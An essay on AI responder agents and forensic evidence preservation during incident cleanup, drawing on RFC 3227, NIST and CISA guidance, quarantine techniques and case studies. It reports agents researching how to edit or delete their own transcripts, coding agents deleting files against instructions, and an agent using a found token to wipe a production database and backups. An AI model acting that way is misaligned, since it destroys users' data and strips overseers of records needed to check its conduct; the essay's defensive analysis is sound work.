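# Should an Autonomous Agent Preserve Forensic Evidence While It Cleans Up?

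## What cleaning up destroys

Digital forensics is the work of using the traces on a computer to find out what happened there and who did it. Incident response is the work of stopping the harm and getting the computer back into use. The two conflict because responders delete malware and wipe disks that investigators would want to examine. System administrators have faced this problem for decades. AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can run commands and change files on their own, now face it too, because organisations have begun to give them some of the cleanup work and because agents sometimes cause the damage themselves.

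The evidence in OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, from June 2026, survived because a server owner downloaded an intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. The owner had found the intruder using the server to attack other people, and passed the directory to OALABS, a security research group. It contained two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the intruder had been running on the server to find weak services, break into them and copy out data. OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the intruder's prompts, the tools the agents used and the model's written reasoning. The directory as a whole documented break-ins at 14 or more companies.

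If the owner had wiped the server first, as most people would want to do after a stranger had used it, they would have been left with only a vague idea that somebody had been on it. Wiping it would have destroyed the names of the 14 companies and the reports Claude had drafted on how it got into each target. It would also have destroyed most of what identified the intruder. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the intruder had asked Claude for help with a résumé that gave a full name, location and education history, and later confirmed a home internet address to it.

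The copy was still incomplete. A copied directory does not include the contents of the server's memory, and the logs did not show whether the intruder ever made any money. But such finds are no longer one-offs. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) covers a similar study by Talos, Cisco's threat research group, which used prompt histories that hackers had accidentally left exposed online.

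### Incidents, cleanup and evidence

An incident is an event that harms a computer system or breaks its rules, whether an attacker, a fault or an agent caused it. Official guidance often defines the term more narrowly. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US standards agency NIST, covers only cybersecurity incidents, not power failures or natural disasters.

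Containment means stopping the incident from spreading or doing more harm, for instance by cutting a machine off from the network. Eradication means removing the cause, such as malware or an account the intruder created. Recovery means restoring the systems to normal use, from backups or by rebuilding them. Cleanup means eradication and recovery together. A responder agent is an AI agent whose job is to contain or clean up an incident.

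Cleanup does most of the damage to evidence, since containment can leave the contents of a machine unchanged. But some containment steps destroy evidence too. The steps that Nelson and colleagues suggest automating include halting an infected container (a packaged program that runs isolated from the rest of the machine), and an abrupt halt loses whatever the program had in memory. They also suggest automating some eradication, so removal without human approval is not new, but an agent can remove more kinds of things.

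Forensic evidence is any record or system state that an investigator can use to work out what happened. Nelson and colleagues count all the data that responders collect as evidence, including data from the many malware incidents that never lead to a prosecution. Some of it is volatile data, which is lost when a process ends or a machine loses power. This includes the contents of memory, the list of running programs, and the open network connections.

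Incidents that involve an AI agent add another kind of evidence, the agent trace, which is the stored record of the agent's instructions, inputs, tool calls, outputs and any visible reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, looked for such traces in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. They installed it on a virtual machine, saved an image of the disk after each task, and compared successive images to see which files had changed. The session transcripts were the richest evidence on the machine. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so an investigator can still find it. Its running logs are easier to lose because they sit in the system's temporary folder, and OpenClaw deletes those older than 24 hours when it starts up.

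Running an agent again may not reproduce a lost trace. Gruber and Hilgert held everything they could constant and still got different traces from identical requests. When asked to set a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of periodic tasks. Configuration files stayed the same across runs, but the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes to itself varied. An investigator who has an ordinary program and its input can often reproduce its behaviour, but this is much less reliable with an agent.

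### What each cleanup action destroys

The table covers seven common actions. Reimaging means overwriting a machine with a clean copy of its software. A snapshot is a copy of a disk, memory or container as it stood at one moment.

| Cleanup action | What it destroys | What may survive elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | The file's name, dates and location; its contents, once the system reuses the space | Backups, snapshots, copies on other machines, fragments on the disk |
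| Killing a process | Its memory, its open connections, any code that existed only in memory | The program file, logs of when it started, network records |
| Rebooting | Everything in memory, including temporary files kept there; sometimes all access to an encrypted disk | Files on an unencrypted disk, logs on other machines |
| Reimaging | Everything on the disk: malware, system logs, user files, local agent traces | Backups, remote logs, an AI provider's own records |
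| Deleting an account | Its permissions and keys, often its files, and the link between a user number in old logs and a name | Login records on other systems, backups of the user directory |
| Clearing logs | The order and timing of events | Copies on a separate log server, dates on the files that changed |
| Removing a container | The files it wrote inside itself, its memory, usually its local logs | The image it started from, storage it shared with other systems, forwarded logs |

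A file fragment recovered after deletion is weaker evidence than the original file. Deletion still seems the mildest of these actions because an examiner can recover at least part of the file on many disks, but NIST cautioned in a 2022 review of the science behind digital forensics that the results may include extraneous material.

Rebooting a machine can destroy evidence. FedVTE, a US government training programme, teaches that shutting down a machine with an encrypted disk can make the decrypted contents permanently inaccessible. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) warns that an attacker may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence. For some agents, a restart also erases the trace of what they did. Gruber and Hilgert compared OpenClaw with published findings on AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents together,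 where the agents' conversation had existed only in memory.

Reimaging destroys the most evidence and is often the most tempting way to clean up. Brezinski and Killalea complained in 2002 that reinstalling a system, which they called the "easy option", had become quick while saving evidence was still laborious. Reinstalling is even easier for a responder agent that can rebuild a server with one command.

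The entries in the table's right-hand column depend on what somebody set up beforehand. Logs survive on a separate server only if the machine was already sending them there. For this reason, CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from the cybersecurity authorities of five countries, recommends remote logging and keeping log data for at least a year. AI systems leave traces in more places than most software does. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues these traces at each stage of a system's life, lists version histories, usage logs from rented hardware, and user data that a third party may still hold after the original company has deleted its own copy.

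AI providers keep records too, for a while. Anthropic retains commercial Claude Code users' data for 30 days by default, though some enterprise customers can arrange for it to retain none. Claude Code also stores transcripts on the user's own machine for 30 days by default. OALABS found sessions that were months old, however, so an investigator should check for old transcripts before assuming they have been deleted. A provider's copy is a poor substitute for a local one because the owner of a hacked server has no account with the provider through which to request the intruder's sessions, and may not know that an AI agent was involved until somebody looks at the disk.

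### What the evidence is for

The most pressing use of the evidence is finding every other affected system. Responders take something distinctive from the machine they know about, such as the malware's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its data) or an address it contacted, and search the rest of the network for it. If the agent deleted the malware and kept neither a copy nor a hash, responders have much less to search for. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on machines that nobody is watching.

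Evidence also helps identify the cause. An agent that removes a malicious program without learning how it got in leaves the same way in open. A CISA advisory lists this as a common mistake and compares it to a game of whack-a-mole. Another mistake it lists is fixing the affected systems before responders have saved the data. CISA acknowledges that people who make these mistakes mean well and are trying to limit the damage.

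Cleaning up can also destroy evidence needed by victims who may not know they are victims. The 14 companies in the OALABS case had no connection with the server's owner, and a wipe would have looked like a complete success to the owner. The person who spends time and storage on keeping evidence is often not the person who needs it, so a responder agent working only for the owner's immediate convenience would undervalue it.

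Records that show who was responsible can also clear innocent people. OALABS used file dates and old sessions to work out that the copy of Claude on the hacked server belonged to a software developer rather than the intruder. The developer had used it for website design and other harmless projects. The session logs showed that an attacker broke into the developer's machine on 2 February 2026 and copied all of it to another server two weeks later. An investigator who had found only the developer's name on the installation could easily have suspected the developer first.

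Most incidents are small and will never be studied, so an agent need not treat every infected laptop as a crime scene. Nelson and colleagues accept that formal evidence procedures might not be worthwhile every time, and tell organisations to weigh the chance of prosecution against the cost of storage. These are much weaker reasons for destroying the only copy of the malware, since finding other infected machines requires it whether or not anyone goes to court.

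### After an attacker, after a fault, after itself

An agent that cleans up after an attacker is dealing with someone else's conduct, and that person usually wants the evidence gone. Some attackers leave "deadman switches", which, as Brezinski and Killalea explain, wipe evidence when the machine drops off the network. Even a sensible containment step, such as disconnecting the machine, can then destroy evidence. The main danger, though, is that the agent acts too hastily.

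Even when a fault has no culprit, evidence can help explain its cause. The usual fix for a frozen database is a restart, but this discards the state that would have explained why it froze, so it is likely to freeze again. An agent also can't safely assume that a problem is only a fault. A very slow server may have a bug, or an intruder may be using it to mine cryptocurrency. The list of running processes would show which, but a restart clears it.

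An agent might delete the wrong database table, restore it from a backup, remove the script that did the damage and report that everything is working. This recovers the data but may destroy the record of which command ran, on whose instruction, and what else it touched. Gruber and Hilgert say the central question in such cases is what the agent did compared with what the user requested, knew or intended. Answering it requires the agent trace and the state of the system before the repair, but the agent that controls both is also a suspect. It can damage this evidence just by cleaning up thoroughly, without meaning to hide anything. Deliberate concealment is also possible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents working on a security benchmark had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts.

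### When tidying becomes loss of evidence

An agent should normally delete the temporary files it created for a job, such as scratch scripts, because leftovers confuse the next person and sometimes contain passwords. But automatic cleanup sometimes removes too much. According to Anthropic, older versions of Claude Code could delete old files from a project's memory folder while removing expired transcripts.

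Deleting a file destroys evidence if it is the only copy and may help to explain an incident that has happened or that the agent has good reason to suspect. A scratch script is rubbish after a job that went well, but if the job took down a production server, the script may be the best record of how that happened.

A tidy agent would empty the temporary folders first, but investigators want their contents early. CISA tells responders to collect scripts and programs from these folders on Linux machines. OpenClaw also keeps its running logs in a temporary folder, and Gruber and Hilgert use them to check the transcripts. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone has altered the transcript. If an agent empties the folder, investigators can no longer make this comparison.

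## The order in which responders collect evidence

Some evidence disappears within seconds and some lasts for years, so responders normally start with whatever will disappear soonest. Brezinski and Killalea called this the order of volatility in their 2002 guidelines, published as RFC 3227 in a series of internet standards documents. NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, have since added their own advice. All of these norms would apply to a responder agent, although the earliest were written for a person with a set of tools on a CD.

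### RFC 3227

Brezinski and Killalea give this order for a typical system:

1. The processor's registers and cache, which hold the data it is using at that instant
2. Memory, the list of running processes, and the tables the machine uses to reach other machines
3. Temporary file systems
4. The disk
5. Relevant logs and monitoring data on other machines
6. The physical configuration and the layout of the network
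7. Archival media, such as backup tapes

In practice, responders start with memory, because any program that tries to read the registers overwrites them. The list is only an example, and responders should work out the right order for each system.

Before collecting anything, the responder lists the systems involved and decides what evidence is likely to be relevant, erring on the side of including too much. The responder then closes off outside ways of changing the evidence, such as a connection through which the intruder could delete files. Next, the responder collects the evidence, most volatile first, and notes how far the system's clock is off so that investigators can line up its logs with those of other machines. These last two steps conflict when closing off access means unplugging the network, because that ends the open connections, which are among the most volatile evidence. It therefore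 makes sense to save a list of those connections before unplugging.

Brezinski and Killalea warn against shutting down too early and disconnecting a machine that may wipe itself. They also warn against two mistakes that an agent could easily make. The first is trusting the programs on the compromised machine. An agent usually investigates by running the machine's own commands, but an intruder may have replaced the command that lists processes with one that hides the malware. Responders should bring their own tools on read-only media, though even these can give false results if the malware has altered the core of the operating system. The second mistake is running a program that changes the access time of every file. Those times can show which files the intruder opened, and an agent may overwrite them if it searches the whole disk for malware, so it should search a copy of the disk instead.

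Responders should also collect first and analyse later. Agents tend to run a command, read the output, and then decide what to run next. This works well for debugging a program, but on a compromised machine each command changes something, and volatile data keeps disappearing while the agent thinks. Collecting evidence without reading it also helps protect privacy. Memory can contain passwords and private messages, and Brezinski and Killalea want responders to keep such data from anyone who would not normally have access to it. An agent can copy a memory image to secure storage without loading any of it into the model.

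Brezinski and Killalea recommend automating collection where possible, "for reasons of speed and accuracy", and want procedures that leave few decisions to the responder. This supports using a script that people have written and tested in advance more than an agent that improvises. They also want independent experts to be able to repeat the method exactly, which is difficult with agents that take different steps when given identical requests, as OpenClaw did. It would be sensible for the agent to decide when and where to run the script, and for the script to collect the evidence. Where an incident involves many machines, several agents could work in parallel, as Brezinski and Killalea suggest for human teams, provided that each machine still gets one careful pass from start to finish.

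### What NIST added, then dropped

NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86, 2006) lists three factors for deciding which data to collect first: how volatile it is, how valuable it is likely to be, and how much effort it takes to get. A router's logs, for example, take much less effort to get than an internet provider's, which usually require a court order.

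For volatile data, NIST recommends saving network connections first, then login sessions, memory, running processes, open files, network settings and the system time. Connections come first because they can time out. This order seems right for most servers, since listing the connections takes about a second and copying the memory can take many minutes. It is debatable, though, because running the command to list them overwrites a little memory, and a good memory image usually contains the list anyway.

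Two other pieces of NIST's advice suit agents well. Organisations should write down in advance when volatile data is worth saving, because responders have to decide very quickly. Responders who are unsure whether evidence needs preserving should preserve it by default.

NIST also compares a normal shutdown with cutting the power. A normal shutdown deletes temporary files and can let malware remove its traces. Cutting the power avoids this but can corrupt open files. An agent will usually choose the normal shutdown because it is the standard way to stop a computer, but it may be the worse choice on a compromised machine.

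NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (SP 800-61 Revision 2, 2012) listed the need to preserve evidence as one of six criteria for choosing how to contain an incident. The others were the potential damage, the availability of services, the time and resources required, how well the measure would work, and how long it would last. NIST advised taking a snapshot early, before responders and administrators had accidentally altered the machine. Like Brezinski and Killalea, it warned that disconnecting a machine can trigger malware that destroys the data on it. It also advised responders to work in pairs where possible, with one person doing the technical work and the other keeping a record.

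The 2012 guide ended its advice on handling incidents with a checklist that put acquiring and preserving evidence at step 4, containment at step 5 and eradication at step 6. NIST added that responders do not always have to follow this exact order, so an agent that isolates a machine before copying its disk does not violate the checklist.

Revision 3, which Nelson and colleagues published in April 2025, replaced all of this. They explain that incidents used to be fairly rare and responders usually dealt with them in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. They also concluded that the details of incident response change too often to keep current in one fixed document. Their version gives short recommendations, organized around NIST's general framework for managing cybersecurity risk.

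The guidance still advises organisations to balance quick recovery against a more thorough investigation, to protect the integrity of incident data and to record where the data came from. It no longer includes the checklist, the advice to take an early snapshot or the warning about malware that reacts to disconnection. The criteria for containment now include the type of incident, the importance of the system and the duration of the measure, but they no longer mention evidence by name. A separate category on analysing incidents now covers evidence.

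NIST is right that commands and tools go out of date, but the advice to take a snapshot before anyone touches the machine remains valid. A developer who gives a responder agent only Revision 3 tells it that evidence matters, but not what to save first. The organisation has to supply the order from the older guides or its own procedures.

ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, covers the same early stage of an investigation. It distinguishes collection, which means taking away the device, from acquisition, which means copying the data on it. A software agent can only copy the data, and on a rented cloud server the same limit applies to everyone except the provider.

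### CISA: save the data before fixing the system

CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for US federal civilian agencies, tell responders to capture memory and a disk image when a machine needs forensic analysis. Responders must contain the intruder, find every way the intruder could get back in, and collect all the evidence before they start eradication.

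In the playbooks, CISA begins its instructions for eradication by telling responders to "eliminate all evidence of compromise", meaning malware and other remnants of the attack. It then tells them, in the next sentence, to make sure they have preserved evidence as necessary. An agent that picked up only the first instruction, perhaps from a summary, might wipe the logs too.

CISA's 2020 joint advisory also warns against two quick fixes that do not look destructive. The first is resetting passwords too early, since the intruder probably has several and can switch to another. The second is blocking the addresses the intruder uses, because new ones are easy to get and responders lose sight of what the intruder does next. Either step can also alert the intruder, who may then hide or do more damage. The notice announcing the advisory (CISA, 2020) is now in an archive of possibly outdated material,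 but CISA's recent emergency orders follow the same sequence.

On 25 September 2025, for example, CISA issued an order about flaws in Cisco firewalls that gave federal agencies until the end of the next day to submit copies of the devices' memory (CISA, 2025). Under CISA's *Core Dump and Hunt Instructions*, agencies had to run a few commands and save the output somewhere other than the firewall before taking a core dump, which is a copy of the memory. Under CISA's *Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices* (2025), an agency that found a compromise had to disconnect the firewall immediately but leave it switched on.

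Software can already do much of this work. *Automating CISA ED 25-03 Compliance for Cisco ASA with Ansible* describes scripts that identify the affected firewalls, save the command output and collect the core dumps. Generating a core dump disrupts the firewall's service, so an agent should know what depends on a firewall before it runs the scripts.

A 2026 order covered Cisco SD-WAN, which organisations use to manage the networks between their sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* lists collecting forensic evidence before applying updates. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems*, the accompanying advice was to save snapshots and logs, patch, and then hunt for signs of compromise. This order matches Brezinski and Killalea's rule of collecting first and analysing later, with patching added between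 the two steps.

Faster patching will make that rule harder to follow. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's summary of a broader directive, reports that agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt much shorter deadlines for fixing the most dangerous flaws. The directive also requires forensic triage, a quick check for signs that someone has used the flaw. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) calls this "post-patch forensic analysis". Responders can do the analysis after patching, but they often have to collect the memory beforehand because many patches restart the device.

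### A compromised cloud server

Suppose a company runs its online shop on a rented cloud server. A monitoring tool reports an unfamiliar process that is sending data to an unknown address. The login log is shorter than it was yesterday. The cloud provider's records show that somebody outside the company is using an access key from the server to download customer files. A responder agent with full access to the server and the cloud account could work in this order:

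1. Start a record outside the server, with the time of each step, and note how far the server's clock is off. Investigators will need to tell the agent's actions apart from the intruder's.
2. Switch off any system that automatically replaces faulty servers. Otherwise it may delete this one when the agent isolates it.
3. Take a snapshot of the disk through the cloud provider's controls. The request takes seconds and runs nothing on the server, and it protects the files if the intruder starts deleting them.
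4. Save the lists of network connections and logged-in users. They can change at any moment, and isolating the server will end most of the connections.
5. Disable the stolen key without deleting it, and save the list of what it could access. Customer data is leaving now, and the next step may take several minutes.
6. Copy the memory, then save the process list, the open files and the suspicious program itself. The memory may hold passwords, recent commands or code that was never on the disk.
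7. Isolate the server with network rules, but leave it running. This stops the process from sending out more data and allows a second memory copy if the first turns out to be faulty.
8. Copy the changed log with its dates, the system journal, and any copies of the log on other machines. Comparing them may show what the intruder removed. CISA notes that the journal on a Linux server is harder to modify than ordinary log files.
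9. Export the cloud provider's records of what the key did. They show which files the intruder took, and they are usually safer from the intruder than anything on the server.
10. Compute hashes of everything, move it to storage that the server's accounts cannot change, and check that the copies open.

Only then should the agent kill the process, build a clean server and issue a new key.

Step 3 collects the disk earlier than its place in the order of volatility. That order exists because some evidence disappears while responders collect the rest, so a step that takes seconds and disturbs nothing can safely go first. Step 7 also departs from RFC 3227, which recommends closing off outside access before collecting evidence. Like step 7, CISA's firewall order had agencies copy the memory before disconnecting.

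Step 5 is the most debatable. It could alert the intruder before the agent has copied the memory, which is the danger CISA describes with early password resets. The 2021 playbooks list changing compromised keys and capturing forensic images together under containment, without putting either first. Here the theft is in progress, so the agent should disable the key first. If nobody had used the key yet, the agent could reasonably copy the memory first. Disabling the key may not end the theft completely, because temporary credentials the intruder obtained with it can keep working until they expire.

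### Where the old order fits badly

RFC 3227 puts the disk fourth because files on an ordinary machine survive a restart. Files inside a container are often lost in a restart, and Kubernetes, the most common system for managing containers, routinely deletes and replaces containers, so these files are nearly as volatile as memory. An agent can often change the container's label so that Kubernetes stops treating it as part of the service and starts a replacement. The service recovers while the original container keeps running for investigators to examine.

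Logs on other machines come fifth, on the assumption that they will still be there later, but cloud logs often expire. Amazon's cloud shows 90 days of account activity by default, so a company that discovers a break-in on the 89th day should export the oldest records before doing almost anything else. NIST's 2006 guide handles this better than a fixed list because it warns that even data on a disk can be short-lived when new log entries overwrite old ones. Cado Security's *Revisiting NIST Forensics Guidance in a Cloud Age* argues that the 2006 guide is as relevant as ever. Cado sells forensics software, but it is right on this point, because responders still need to compare each source's value, its volatility and the effort of collecting it, even though the results of that comparison have changed.

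None of these guides covers an AI agent's working context, which is the instructions, files and tool results in the model's input during a session. Some agents save all of it in their traces. Others save only part, or keep it only in memory and lose it when the session ends, as happened with AutoGen. In long sessions, many agents also replace older material with a summary when the context fills up, so evidence can disappear while the agent is still running.

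If an agent is a suspect in the incident, responders should collect its context early, at about the same point as memory. They should first take away its ability to act, for instance by revoking its credentials, and then export the session before they stop the program. Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute for the export, because its answer is a new account that may be wrong, and the exchange adds to the context they are trying to preserve.

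Evidence can also be lost from the responder agent's own context. If the agent lists the running processes and kills a suspicious one, the only copy of that list may be in its context. It should write each result to storage outside the compromised machine before acting on it.

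## Quarantine instead of deletion

Quarantine means moving or locking a suspect object so that it can do no harm but people can still examine or restore it. It gives a responder agent most of the benefit of deletion, because malware that cannot run does no further damage.

Quarantine requires more than leaving an object in place or copying it. An agent that only reports a suspicious program preserves the file for now, but the program can still run, and the intruder or a routine cleanup job can still delete it. If the agent only takes a snapshot of a server, the server can keep attacking other machines. Quarantine therefore often takes two steps, such as copying a container's memory and then stopping the container.

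| Object | What the agent does | What survives | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Moves it to a locked store | Contents, hash, original location | Move it back |
| Process | Freezes it | Memory, open files, its own end of each connection | Unfreeze it |
| Machine | Blocks its network traffic, except to the security service | Disk, memory, running programs | Lift the block |
| Disk or memory | Takes a snapshot, then isolates or stops the original | The state at that moment | Build a new disk from the copy; a memory image is usually only for reading |
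| Container | Saves a checkpoint, then stops it | Memory, open files, connection details | Restore the checkpoint, normally in a sandbox |
| Account | Disables it | Permissions, files, the link between user number and name | Enable it |
| Key | Deactivates it and records its identifier, permissions and last use | The record, and the key's entry in old logs | Reactivate it after a false alarm; otherwise issue a new one |
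| Message or database row | Hides it or marks it as deleted | Contents, author, dates | Remove the mark |

### Files

Antivirus programs have quarantined files for decades. Kaspersky's *RESTORE. Restoring files from Quarantine* describes a store on the computer that keeps files encrypted so they cannot threaten the machine. Software from Palo Alto Networks also lists which machine each file came from, its path, what quarantined it and when. An agent that moves a file itself should record the same details, along with the file's hash, owner, permissions and dates, some of which can change in the move.

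Some quarantine tools also destroy evidence. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a file* describes the "Stop and quarantine file" action in Defender for Endpoint, its security product for company networks. The action also stops the running process and deletes persistent data such as registry keys, Windows settings that malware often uses to start itself after a reboot. Stopping the process erases its memory, and deleting the persistent data may remove the clearest sign of how the malware kept coming back.

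An agent using Defender should therefore collect an "investigation package" first. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* lists what the package contains on Windows, including the programs set to start automatically, the running processes and the network connections. The package does not include a full copy of memory, so the agent has to collect that separately.

Restoring a file can also be clumsy. Microsoft's command has to run on each affected machine, and it restores every custom-blocked file that Defender quarantined there in the last 30 days. Restoring one harmless file this way could release real malware with it. Defender's antivirus removes quarantined items after 90 days by default, according to Microsoft, so anything an investigation may need should go to separate evidence storage well before then.

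### Processes and containers

An agent can pause a Linux process with a stop signal and resume it with a continue signal, but other programs can notice the stop signal, and the process itself can react to the continue signal. An example in the Linux kernel documentation's *Cgroup Freezer* uses these signals to pause and resume one command shell running inside another, and both shells exit. Malware could respond to the continue signal by erasing itself.

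The freezer avoids this by pausing a whole group of processes from inside the kernel, without sending them anything they can detect at the time, though they could notice afterwards that the clock has jumped. In the newer version, documented by the Linux kernel developer Gushchin, an administrator writes a "1" to a control file, and every process in the group stays stopped until somebody unfreezes the group. Freezing can take a while, so an agent should confirm that every process has stopped before copying the memory. It should also check what else is in the group, because a healthy database in the same group will freeze too.

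Kubernetes can save a copy of a running container, including its memory, as a checkpoint. The feature relies on CRIU, a tool for saving and restoring Linux processes. When Kubernetes (2022) introduced it, it explained that the copy can be made without being detected from inside the container and that investigators can restore it in a sandbox many times. According to CRIU, they can read the process memory, network sockets and open files from a checkpoint. A cloud provider's disk snapshot includes much less because it copies only the data on disk, which Sysdig, a container security company, calls the cold state.

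Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* saves a checkpoint by default to the disk of the machine that hosts the container, so an agent should move it elsewhere before anyone replaces that machine. Containers that use more memory take longer to copy. The agent may not have permission to make a checkpoint, because this interface is usually open only to cluster administrators, according to *KEP-2008*, the Kubernetes proposal for the feature. Preserving evidence does not justify giving a responder agent an administrator's powers. A small service that only makes checkpoints on request would be safer.

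### Machines

Isolating a machine with Defender cuts it off from the network but leaves it connected to Microsoft's security service, which continues to monitor it. An administrator can release it at any time with a button. Microsoft has also begun to isolate compromised machines automatically, so neither a person nor an AI agent has to start the quarantine.

Some machines are poorly suited to full isolation. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V also cuts off every virtual machine it hosts. For domain controllers, which handle logins for a whole company, Microsoft blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic. Administrators can make exceptions for essential tools on an isolated machine, but Microsoft warns that every exception weakens the isolation.

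### Accounts, keys and records

Disabling an account stops new logins but may not end open sessions, so the agent should save a list of those sessions and then end them. For a key, it should keep the identifier and permissions but not another copy of the secret. It must also deactivate the key, because a stolen key that still works can be reused, as happened in July 2026 in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

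The effects of these switches may be harder to reverse than the switches themselves. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five classes (no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible) and puts changes to access and credentials in "hard to recover". An administrator can re-enable a payment system's account in seconds, but this does not bring back the orders that failed while it was off.

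Programmers usually soft-delete a database row by marking it so that ordinary queries skip it. An email system can similarly move a phishing message to a hidden folder. Both methods keep the contents available to investigators. However, a program that ignores the mark can still read the row, and hiding a message doesn't help someone who has already clicked its link.

### Reversing a false alarm

Quarantine is worthwhile even when nobody will investigate, because the agent may be wrong about what it is removing. If an agent is right 99% of the time when it calls a file malware, ten of every thousand files it removes will be harmless. Someone can restore those ten from quarantine, but if the agent deleted them, they can be recovered only if backups exist.

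Agents already make many such mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. One agent deleted files when the user had asked it to archive them. Another deleted all the project's code when it was supposed to delete only the files it had created. Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about files they lost for good than about files they quickly recovered.

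The agents often failed to notice the damage. In 68% of the cases where the reports described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. An undo that works only if the agent realises its mistake immediately would have been little help to these users.

A false alarm still does some damage under quarantine. If the agent quarantines a file that an important program needs, the program stops working until someone restores the file. Defender displays a warning before it quarantines a file that is widely used across an organisation, and a responder agent should ask a person before quarantining such a file.

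### How quarantine fails

Moving a malicious file does not necessarily stop the malware. On Linux, a running program normally keeps running after its file is moved, and it may write a new copy of itself. The agent should freeze the process before moving the file, then look for scheduled jobs or other processes that could restart the malware.

Freezing a process can break its network connections, because the computer at the other end may time out during the pause. CRIU captures active sockets along with memory, according to *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring agents' state, but the remote computer can still close the connection. A frozen process can also hold a database lock, which blocks healthy programs that need it. If the agent expects an investigation to take hours, it should usually copy the memory and then terminate the process.

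Isolating a machine can alert an intruder, who will notice the lost connection. On Windows, Defender also displays a notice on the isolated machine, so a suspected employee would see it. An intruder with access to other machines may start deleting evidence there, so an agent that knows of several compromised machines should isolate them at the same time where it can.

Isolation can also end by accident or be hard to end. On Linux, Defender's isolation stops when an administrator adds or changes a firewall rule on the machine, so an agent that isolates a Linux server and then tightens its firewall could put the intruder back online. A machine that sends all its traffic through a VPN may be unable to reach Microsoft's service once isolated. Microsoft offers a script that forces a Windows machine out of isolation, but the script works only on the machine it was made for and expires after three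 days. The agent should check how it will reach a machine before isolating it.

A memory image is roughly as large as the machine's memory, so saving one can fill up storage. If the agent writes it to the compromised machine's own disk, it may overwrite deleted files that an examiner could have recovered, or leave no room for new logs. The agent should check the free space first and write the image elsewhere. If there is not enough space for everything, it should save the logs, the malware and its hash before large disk images.

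Memory images and checkpoints also contain live secrets. Kubernetes warns that a checkpoint typically holds all the memory of the container's processes, possibly including encryption keys. Only the root user should be able to read it on the original machine, but whoever owns the file after a transfer can read everything in it. An agent that uploads a checkpoint to a shared company folder gives working passwords to its colleagues and to anyone who breaks into their accounts. The agent should encrypt the file, restrict access to it, and replace the secrets that were in memory.

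The credentials that let an agent delete data may also let it delete the backups, which agents often cite to justify a deletion. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane identified it as Cursor's agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and wrote that it had also deleted the backups stored with the database.

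Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, gave a slightly different version of events. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine that gave it power over the whole account. The deletion spread to the customer's backups and made them look unavailable, although Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported that the company first believed its data and backups were unrecoverable, and that Railway later restored them. PocketOS was lucky that Railway had copies PocketOS did not know about. An agent should count a backup as protection only if the agent's own credentials cannot delete it and somebody has checked that it restores.

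### Who makes the deletion recoverable

Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo this kind of deletion, but its API deleted the data immediately. An agent that made the same mistake through the dashboard could have recovered the data. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions and now delays deleting the backups too.

This differs from teaching the agent to choose quarantine. An agent that makes the choice itself can adapt to the circumstances, for example by isolating a server but leaving it running, or by copying a process's memory before stopping it. But it has to remember to choose quarantine every time. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 38 involved an agent ignoring an explicit instruction. In 28, a long session had pushed the instruction out of the model's input, so even a very obedient model could not have followed it.

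Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that makes deletions recoverable whichever command causes them. Blocking the usual delete command is not enough, because an agent can delete the same file through a Python program. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent and records the deletion in a journal, but leaves the real file untouched. The user later reviews the changes and commits or discards them. The agent cannot commit anything. In one of the paper's examples, a malicious script adds an attacker's login key and deletes the machine's audit log. The user can see both changes in the review while the real log is still on the disk.

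If a responder agent deletes malware in YoloFS, the file disappears from the agent's view but stays where it was for every program outside YoloFS. The agent could report that it had removed the malware while the malware was still running. So a recoverable delete can preserve evidence without quarantining the malware, and the file is permanently lost once the user commits the change. A delete tool for incident response should immediately move the file to a locked store and keep it there until someone other than the agent approves its destruction.

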